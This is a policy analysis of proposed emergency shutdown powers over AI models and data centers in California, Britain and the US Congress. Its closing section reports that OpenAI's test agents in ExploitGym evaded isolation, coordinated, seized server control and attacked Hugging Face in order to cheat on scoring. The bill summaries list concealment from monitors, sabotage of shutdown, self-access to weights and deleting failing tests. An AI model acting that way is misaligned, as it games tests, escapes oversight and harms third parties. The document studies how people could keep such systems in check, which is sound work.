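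One of ITIF's complaints supports a safe harbor. A provider that looks for abuse on its machines may become liable for what it finds, but it may face claims from victims if it does nothing. If it interrupts service to a customer who turns out to be legitimate, it has little legal protection. ITIF noted that American banks, which must report suspicious transactions, have a safe harbor that cloud companies lack.

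This argument overstates the danger when the customer is American and on standard terms, because those contracts already give a wrongly suspended customer very little recourse. It is more convincing for large customers with negotiated contracts, foreign customers and smaller providers. ITIF thought the dilemma discouraged smaller providers in particular from looking for attackers on their own machines.

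### What became of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule by the time President Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the basis for the reports on training runs and the requirements for foreign resellers. He left in place his own 2021 order, the original basis for the identity checks and account restrictions. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since then, and the proposed rule is not legally binding.

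Objections from the cloud industry and its allies do not fully explain this outcome. A change of president removed the basis for the AI provisions, and the department had already spent four years on the 2021 order without finishing the rule. But the rule would only have required providers to collect names and file reports. Requiring them to cut off paying customers within hours would probably meet stronger resistance.

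### What an inspector could have checked

Officials could have enforced much of both proposals before an emergency, though mostly by examining documents. The table shows what they could have learned in advance.

| What an official wants to know | SB 1047 | Commerce rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the machines? | The attorney general could request the operator's records | The department could demand the written program within ten days and request an audit |
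| Is a large training run under way? | The operator assessed the customer's intentions | The provider reported within 15 days, for foreign customers only |
| Can the provider shut a customer down? | It needed written procedures and the capability, but no test | No general requirement |
| Does the provider close accounts when it should? | No evidence | The provider listed unverified foreign accounts and the dates on which it would close them |

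The last row describes the most useful evidence in either proposal. An inspector could compare the planned closing dates with what happened to learn whether a provider's staff closed accounts on time. These would be real closures, though mostly small ones with plenty of warning.

SB 1047 required the more relevant capability but gave officials little way to verify it. An unannounced drill would have helped. An inspector could have picked a test account, asked the operator to stop it, and timed the shutdown. This would have shown whether the controls worked, the night shift knew how to use them, and the data survived. California could have required a successful drill before an operator rented out a large cluster, much as Texas requires a power cutoff in advance.

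Some failures would appear only when a provider tried to stop a major customer. A test account has no hospital depending on it, no copies of its model on another company's machines, and no lawyers insisting that the alarm is false. Most importantly, a drill cannot show whether an executive would halt a customer worth $1 billion a year. Under SB 1047, an operator could have passed every inspection and still faced no penalty for refusing to stop a dangerous model.

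## The British proposal for a last-resort power over data centers

SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to shut a customer down, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. A 2026 British proposal included both the requirement and the power. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of Parliament, tabled it as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. The campaign group ControlAI helped him propose it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

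### The test for an emergency

The text, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), would let regulations give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to direct the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that a data center uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant network or information system (broadly, the systems that essential services depend on);
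- an AI system used or deployed by a data center caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously; and
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to severe and large-scale harm to human life, large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, or significant damage to Britain's security, defense or intelligence capabilities.

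"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard of proof, so a minister could act on incomplete evidence, but the compromise must already exist. In a Commons debate on June 2, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said the government could also act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong, and that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI. The text of his new clause 12 is narrower on both points. Australia's law and the 2010 American bill cover imminent incidents, which the clause does not mention.

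An AI system also counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. If a developer found that a model it was still training had deceived its staff, the minister could not use the power, because nobody outside the company would have access to the model. The clause mentions superintelligent AI only as a topic for reports that the minister would have to publish every six months.

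If the clause had passed, the government would still have had to write regulations to create the power. The clause provides that regulations "may" confer it, so a government that disliked the idea could have declined to write them. Once the power existed, the minister could use it without advance notice, consultation or a court's approval, but would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. A direction would have no expiry date, unlike an Australian authorization.

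### Equipment, drills and penalties

The regulations would also have to impose requirements on the operators of data centers used to train, deploy or run AI. Operators would need to:

- install whatever equipment they need to carry out a shutdown;
- provide secure channels through which the minister can reach them;
- hold regular emergency exercises; and
- complete a post-mortem before restarting, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence.

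This capability requirement is stronger than SB 1047's, which included no drills. The secure channel matters because an attacker could forge a shutdown order to take data centers offline. In the Commons debate of June 16, MPs worried that China could remotely disable Chinese-made buses in European cities, according to Hansard (2026). A shutdown channel into every large data center would attract the same kind of attacker, so it would need strong protection.

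Failing to meet any of these requirements would be a crime, though the Commons text sets no maximum sentence. The text does not expressly make it a crime to defy a shutdown order, so an operator with the right equipment and a good record in drills could refuse one and argue that it had committed no offense. The regulations could prevent this by adding a requirement to obey, since the clause's list is open-ended.

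The regulations could also let the minister, or someone the minister designates, close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk. But this power depends on a reasonable belief that someone has committed the offense, is committing it or may be about to. A well-prepared operator that refused an order might therefore avoid these actions as well as prosecution.

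After taking direct action, the minister would have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and explain its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would receive as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown, but under the clause the notice comes after the action. One supporter told the Commons that any operator served with a direction could go to the High Court at once. However, the clause expressly gives that right only after the minister has used the direct powers. An operator that obeyed a direction would probably have to seek ordinary judicial review.

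Compensation could cover losses that immunity does not, such as the operator's own lost revenue. But the clause does not specify who would pay or for which losses, so no operator could count on compensation during an emergency.

The clause gives operators no express immunity for obeying a direction and no protection for halting before one arrives. If customers sued, an operator could rely only on its contracts and, if it had obeyed a direction, on the defense that the law required it to comply.

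### From the Commons to the Lords

On June 16, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy argued, without giving an estimate, that new clause 12 would cost very little compared with the losses from major cyberattacks. Her claim is plausible for a landlord that already has separate switches for each tenant's electricity, but less so for a cloud company that would have to isolate one model among thousands of workloads. It leaves out the cost of using the power. She also said the clause included proportionality, but its wording does not require the minister to choose the least disruptive option. The clause would not stop a minister from closing a whole building when halting one model would have been enough.

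The Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reintroduced the clause as an amendment, with several changes. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to August 14, includes his amendment, though the press dated it to September.

| | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's version |
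|---|---|---|
| AI systems the minister could halt | Those a data center uses or deploys | Those deployed on a substantial scale |
| Who must prepare for a shutdown | Data-center operators | Data-center operators and AI providers |
| Maximum sentence for not preparing | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

An "AI provider" is anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, which includes most large model operators. Including them was an important improvement because a model operator can stop one model without affecting the rest of the data center. In the new version, Clement-Jones also added a subsection on sentences but did not update the cross-references after it. Read literally, the minister's duty to give reasons applied to that subsection instead of the one on direct action, a drafting error that Parliament could easily have corrected.

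The government rejected the proposal on September 11. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The spokesperson added that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials left open the possibility of more targeted measures.

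On October 12 the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including by learning from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and consultation with industry.

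In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, Jack Miller explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own agents, links the change to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He objects that companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

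The government's clause would help officials investigate an AI emergency but not stop one. The bill's general reporting rules have a similar limitation, because an attack that unfolds in hours could be over before the first report arrives. Regulated companies would have up to 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident to notify their regulator and 72 hours to send a full report, according to a summary from UK Parliament.

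The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. On December 1, 10 Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, including that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Neither announcement gives a minister the power to order a data center to shut down.

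### Could ministers use another power?

Part 4 of the same bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a Commons committee that the bill would also bring large data centers under Britain's cybersecurity regulations for the first time (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Their operators should therefore be among the companies that can receive directions.

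The Secretary of State could issue these directions quickly. A committee member's speech in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* noted that the Secretary of State would have wide discretion, on national security grounds, to act without giving reasons or consulting. Directions would override conflicting requirements in other laws. The speaker also warned that they could interrupt companies' commercial activities.

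It is less certain that a minister could use Part 4 to halt a customer's AI model. The bill regulates data centers mainly to keep them secure and running. If a model in a secure data center were attacking an electricity network, the minister would have to argue that the power also covered dangers the data center's customer posed to others. If that argument succeeded, the direction would override other statutes, but the operator could still face contract claims.

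Clement-Jones said the government lacked a "clear" statutory power to order an emergency shutdown, which leaves open whether less explicit powers could be used. Part 4 might provide one, but only after the bill becomes law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows ministers to make temporary regulations in a grave emergency, but it predates modern AI and a minister would have to draft the regulations during the crisis. With a dedicated power, officials would not have to settle these questions during an attack.

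### Models that run abroad

The government's objection is strongest when the model runs outside Britain. Suppose a British company's customer-service program runs in London but sends each question to a model in Virginia. Shutting down the London data center would stop the program, but the model would keep running for everyone else. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, gives a similar example of a European company whose application runs in Frankfurt but calls a model hosted elsewhere.

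Clement-Jones's version might reach the model's operator, because it covers any AI provider whose system is available to a substantial number of people in Britain. But the threat of prison would put little pressure on a company with no staff or property there, and more on a large American company with a London office. If criminals were running a copy of a model on rented machines abroad, neither version would help, and their targets would have to block the traffic themselves.

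The American government, by contrast, can control access to models that American companies run. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that Onwurah told the Commons the American government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. British users may depend on a foreign model that another government can switch off but the British government cannot.

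The objection is much weaker when the model runs in Britain. Suppose attackers are using 8,000 processors, all in one British data center. A shutdown stops the attack until they restart the model from a copy elsewhere, which may give their targets hours or days to repair the weakness. If only 2,000 of the processors are in Britain, a shutdown removes a quarter of the attackers' capacity, or less if they can quickly rent replacements. That might still be worthwhile during an attack on a power grid, but it would not end the emergency.

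The government's statement was also about blocking access to models, whereas Sobel's clause was about halting machines in British data centers. The possibility that attackers will use foreign machines doesn't justify leaving British ones running. The same reasoning would justify leaving British data centers insecure, yet the government's own bill regulates their security.

Before the government rejected the proposal, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, addressed the domestic case in a post quoted by Computer Weekly. He said the power would help when someone used British data centers for cyberattacks or was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. He argued that a country unable to stop such threats on its own soil was not truly sovereign over AI. His answer is good on cyberattacks but overstates what the clause would do about superintelligence, since an unreleased model would not meet the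 test.

To stop threats from abroad, the sponsors need other countries to act. In a later article, Sobel called for international talks and urged the government to make AI safety part of its G20 presidency in 2027. If the main hosting countries each had a power like this, attackers would have fewer countries to operate from. But each country would also have to use its power to protect the others. Sobel's clause requires that systems relevant to the British bill be compromised, so a minister might be unable to halt a model in Manchester that was attacking only a French bank.

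### What cloud companies said

The British cloud company Civo supported the Lords proposal. Its chief executive, Mark Boost, called emergency powers over AI systems and data centers "a necessary safeguard" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He thought Britain also needed to reduce its dependence on foreign technology companies, which he said already gave foreign powers a kill switch over British infrastructure.

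Civo has a commercial reason to make that argument, because it competes with the American companies that Boost wants Britain to rely on less. Its support shows that a cloud company can accept a shutdown power in principle, but it is poor evidence of how Amazon or Microsoft would respond. They would have more large customers to lose. Together they have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, according to the competition regulator's estimate, which Onwurah cited.

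Customers may be harder to persuade than Civo. ITPro reports that 74% of respondents to a survey by Proton, a Swiss seller of privacy-focused online services, worried about losing access to their services. ITPro links this to fears that the American government might cut off cloud services in Europe. Proton benefits from such fears too, but a British shutdown power could make foreign customers worry similarly about data centers in Britain.

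### A building shared with hospitals

ThoughtSpot's executive warned that an emergency shutdown could halt everything else running on the same infrastructure. A hypothetical case shows how that might happen under new clause 12. A landlord owns a 40-megawatt data center near London and rents 30 megawatts to a cloud company and the rest to other tenants. The cloud company's customers include several hospitals, which together see 6,000 outpatients a day, and an AI company that offers a model to the public. The model breaks into the control systems of an electricity network, and engineers fear a regional blackout. The minister has reasonable grounds for all three parts of the test.

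The landlord can only cut off all 30 megawatts or none, whereas the cloud company could suspend the AI company's account and leave the hospitals' systems running. But Sobel's clause applies the preparation requirements to whoever "operates a data centre", which may mean only the landlord. Clement-Jones's version would bind the AI company, but still might not bind the cloud company. The company best able to halt the AI company without disrupting the hospitals could therefore have no secure channel to the minister and no practice in carrying out an order.

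Suppose the minister orders the whole building to shut down for a day. Hospital staff switch to paper and lose 2,000 appointments, a third of their total. One MP told the Commons on June 16 that the National Health Service had lost more than 11,000 appointments and procedures to cyberattacks in the previous year. Delayed test results for emergency patients could do more harm than the missed appointments. A shutdown might still be justified, because a blackout could affect these hospitals and many others. But if the cloud company could have suspended the account just as quickly, the hospitals would have lost service unnecessarily.

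Restarting could take longer than the emergency, because the clause would require the data center to complete its post-mortem and take measures against a recurrence before resuming operations. If that took three more days, the hospitals would lose another 6,000 appointments while waiting for an investigation into another party's model. The regulations would need to let customers not involved in the incident restart first.

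The minister might not know the hospitals were there. Onwurah said the government does not track its dependence on Amazon and Microsoft across departments, although the NHS has multi-year cloud agreements. Another part of the bill might help, because it lets regulators designate suppliers as critical if their outages would have serious cascading effects, as Narayan explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026). Officials could ask those suppliers in advance which buildings they use and which services need a backup elsewhere.

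The regulations could also require data centers to put AI clusters on separate power circuits. Sobel's clause would make planning authorities consider government guidance on using their powers to support the scheme, so a council could ask about separate circuits before approving a new building. If a model ran on its own machines in its own hall, separate circuits would allow its power to be cut without shutting down the machines the hospitals use. If the model and the hospitals shared a cloud company's machines, the regulations would have to require the company to be able to suspend a single customer and to practice doing it.

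## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

Britain's government rejected a shutdown power in September 2026, but a similar proposal is still before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because the attack began in a test. The bill imposes a capability requirement and a suspension duty on companies that offer powerful models to others. A compute provider that only rents out machines has no duties under it.

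### The required switch

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under those rules, each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky; and
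- shut the model down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow a model's responses, limit users' access, cut the model's computing power, disable one capability, or move customers who depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies would have to be able to cut computing power, but the bill only requires the department to consider making that mandatory. The company that runs the model would make these cuts. If it rents its machines, the bill doesn't require the cloud company to take any of them back.

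Unlike the British clause, the bill doesn't require drills, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch didn't work. The department would publish standards for shutting models down, but following them would be voluntary.

The 90-day deadline is also ambitious, given that the rule on reporting cyber incidents is still unfinished after four years. The department could order halts as soon as the bill became law, because that power does not depend on the rules. Until the rules took effect, companies would have no duty to prepare for such orders.

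### What must happen before an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
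- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission.

Nothing that happens in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or in other structured testing counts.

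The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, and the Secretary could not order a halt solely because a developer's tests showed that its model could help someone design a pathogen. The British clause has the same limit.

This may matter less in practice than it seems, because the definition of a loss of control is so broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The Secretary could often cite some incident well before anyone died, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

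It would be harder for the Secretary to learn of an emergency in time. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, as under California's law. In an emergency lasting hours, the Secretary would have to rely on a warning from a victim, an intelligence agency or a company that chose to report early.

The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the department no direct access to its servers. As soon as practicable, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its operation), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Preserving the weights would let the company restart the model after a false alarm.

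The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order. The order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would have to report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

### When a cloud company would qualify

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It binds a company that meets three conditions:

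1. It operates a covered model, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the model available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year.

A cloud company can meet all three by reselling someone else's model. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs the model on its own machines and charges customers for each request. The cloud company operates the model and offers it to others. If customers paid $600 million for it last year, the cloud company appears to qualify. But the bill does not define gross revenue, so if the company passed $400 million of that to the developer and counted only the remaining $200 million as revenue, it could argue that it did not meet the revenue requirement.

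Now suppose the developer rents processors from the same cloud company, runs the model itself and sells access to it. Even if the developer paid $5 billion a year, the cloud company would be earning that money from computing, not from the model, and would not be offering the model to anyone. A landlord that supplies only space and power is even further from qualifying. One cloud company could therefore have to halt the copy of a model that it resells but have no duty to halt the copy that the developer runs on rented machines in the same building.

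Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks the bill is aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she says few companies will reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary businesses that use a chatbot.

The threshold also leaves gaps. If a developer and three cloud companies sell the same model, and one of the cloud companies earns only $300 million from it, the Secretary could order the other three sellers to stop but not that one. The developer might be able to withdraw the model under its contract with that company, but that could take longer than shutting it down directly.

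A larger problem is that the third condition, read literally, may exclude new models because it concerns a particular model's revenue in the previous calendar year. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer might not be covered for that model until January 2028. The newest models are often the most capable, and their developers have had the least time to learn how they behave. A court might treat successive versions as one technology, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by having the bill count a company's revenue from all its covered models.

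The department could address some of these gaps itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days and every year after that. It might try to add compute providers, but they could argue that a power to "update" a definition does not let the department regulate an industry that Congress left out.

Without such a change, if a developer that rented its machines from a cloud company refused an order, the department could ask the cloud company to help but could not require it to. Terms like AWS's would let the company agree.

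### No protection for halting

The bill as introduced gives companies no immunity from liability for complying with it. A cloud company that resold the model could face claims from its customers, who would lose a service, and from the developer, which would lose its share of the sales. The 2010 cybersecurity bill would have protected the companies it bound from most such claims.

The bill also has no safe harbor for a company that halts a model before an order arrives. The department would have to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply when setting a fine, but this would not protect the company from legal claims by its customers. The bill would not change the legal position of a compute provider outside its coverage, whether the provider halted a customer's workload or left it running.

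### Would the fine deter refusal?

A company that violated its ordinary duties could owe up to $2 million a day. The maximum rises to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a full year, for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order.

A company that barely qualifies earns $500 million a year in revenue from the model, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine would be more than 14 times that daily revenue, so almost any company in that position would obey.

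The largest developers have much more revenue to protect. A developer that earned $73 billion a year would take in $200 million a day:

$73 billion ÷ 365 = $200 million

$20 million ÷ $200 million = 10%

Such a developer could pay the maximum fine every day and keep 90% of its revenue. But an order might stop only one of its models. Suppose that model brings in a quarter of the developer's revenue, or $50 million a day, and halting it saves $20 million a day in computing costs. Obeying would then cost the developer $30 million a day, while refusing would cost $20 million in fines. If half the lost business moved to an earlier version with the same profit margin, obeying would cost only $15 million, less than the fine. An order could therefore be much easier to enforce if the developer can switch customers to an earlier version.

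The fine is also less certain than the order. The department could impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and could set it below the maximum. The bill excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed during an attack could repair it three weeks later and argue that it owed no fine.

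Other consequences would probably matter more to the largest developers. The department could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a judge's order would risk contempt. If people died after a company refused to halt its model, the refusal would also be strong evidence in their families' lawsuits. These risks would put pressure on executives, but a lawsuit takes time, so a developer that wanted to run its model for only one more day might still be able to.

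### Supporters and critics

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs a clear process for stopping a system that escapes control. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

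Lieu also cited the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The episode is good evidence for creating a power designed for halting AI, because Americans lost access under a law aimed at foreigners. It also suggests that the developer of a hosted model can already cut off all its users, so the capability requirement is less burdensome than it might sound.

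MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* lists ControlAI, which helped draft the British clause, and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's public backers. All the supporters it names are technology and AI safety groups, and none is a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. A month earlier, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, which supports the bill's general idea but was not a comment on the bill itself.

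The bill places no requirements on Amazon, Microsoft and Google when they rent out machines, but it could bind them when they sell access to models. Extending it to all compute providers would give these companies a much stronger reason to oppose it. Bhargava expects some opposition even to the current version, because building shutdown functions into existing systems is costly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the bill's most detailed critic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and thinks it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He is particularly worried about the government being able to switch off a technology that carries information and speech.

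The bill offers some protection against this. The Secretary must identify a covered incident, keep the order proportionate, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. A model that gives answers an administration dislikes has not escaped control if its developer intended those answers. But the Secretary makes the first judgment about what the developer intended, and the order takes effect before any court reviews it. Thierer's concern is justified because the definition of lost control is so broad and orders have no expiry date. Having orders expire after a few weeks unless the Secretary makes new findings would reduce the danger without slowing the first order.

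Thierer also expects the law to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. Bhargava reports that some business customers already ask AI vendors for similar controls in their contracts. This is some evidence that the market can produce these controls without a law, and that customers would still ask for more than a legal minimum. But customers mainly want to stop a model that is harming their own business. A legal minimum is useful because they have less reason to pay for a switch that protects strangers. Thierer's objection is stronger if nobody tests the switch, because a company could then comply on paper with little idea whether its switch worked. Mandatory drills would address much of that concern.

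His last objection is that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI to commercial drones, where he believes years of approvals held the United States back. The comparison is weak because the AI Kill Switch Act would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Customers might still prefer a foreign model that the US government could not switch off. Opponents of the Commerce Department's customer rule gave a similar warning about cloud services.

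### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The rival *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, is mainly about transparency, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping to create or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

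| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the Secretary must find | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Models still in development or used only internally | Not covered | Covered |
| Who must obey | The company that operates and sells the model | The developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them |
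| How long the order lasts | No expiry date | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Prison for willful defiance | None | Up to 10 years |
| Immunity for obeying | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds, though the developer could ask the department for an expedited hearing. The largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the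 Secretary. The bill would protect these verifiers from most lawsuits, but not developers or cloud companies.

An order could also bind a compute provider, because it would apply to anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the activity that the Secretary had suspended. Courts use similar wording to bind people who help a party defy an injunction. If the Secretary sent a cloud company a copy of the order and the developer kept running the model on the company's machines, the company might be breaking the law by continuing to supply the developer. The company could argue that renting out machines on its usual terms is not joint action, but its executives would risk prison by relying on that argument.

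This is much closer to a suspension duty for compute providers than anything in H.R. 9917, but it depends on the developer's involvement. If criminals stole a model and ran it on a cloud company's machines, they would not be acting with the developer, so an order against the developer probably would not bind the cloud company. H.R. 9917 would not cover that company either.

The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such an action only if it expressly referred to Section 8, which H.R. 9917 does not do. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security to address such a risk was unenforceable, though orders about lesser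 incidents might still be enforceable. Adding a reference to Section 8 to H.R. 9917 would solve the problem, and Congress would do well to do so before an emergency.

### Prospects in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

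The bill's prospects may improve in the new Congress. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Their party will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety that already has more than two dozen members. However, Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Lieu to keep pushing for the bill but considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

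The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote it, may no longer agree on it. Obernolte has not endorsed Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter laws. Trahan published an outline of her changes on November 19 but had not released the new text by the end of the month. Lieu is drafting his own bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject any federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones.

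## Two AI emergencies of 2026 tested against both designs

H.R. 9917 followed two events in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, and officials knew which company to contact. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were until the attack was over.

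The delay before a halt has up to four parts. Someone has to detect the danger, someone has to decide that it justifies a halt, an official may have to order a company to act, and the company has to carry out the halt. A suspension duty and a safe harbor can each shorten only some of these parts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on isolating them from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research,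 an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorized messages and internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

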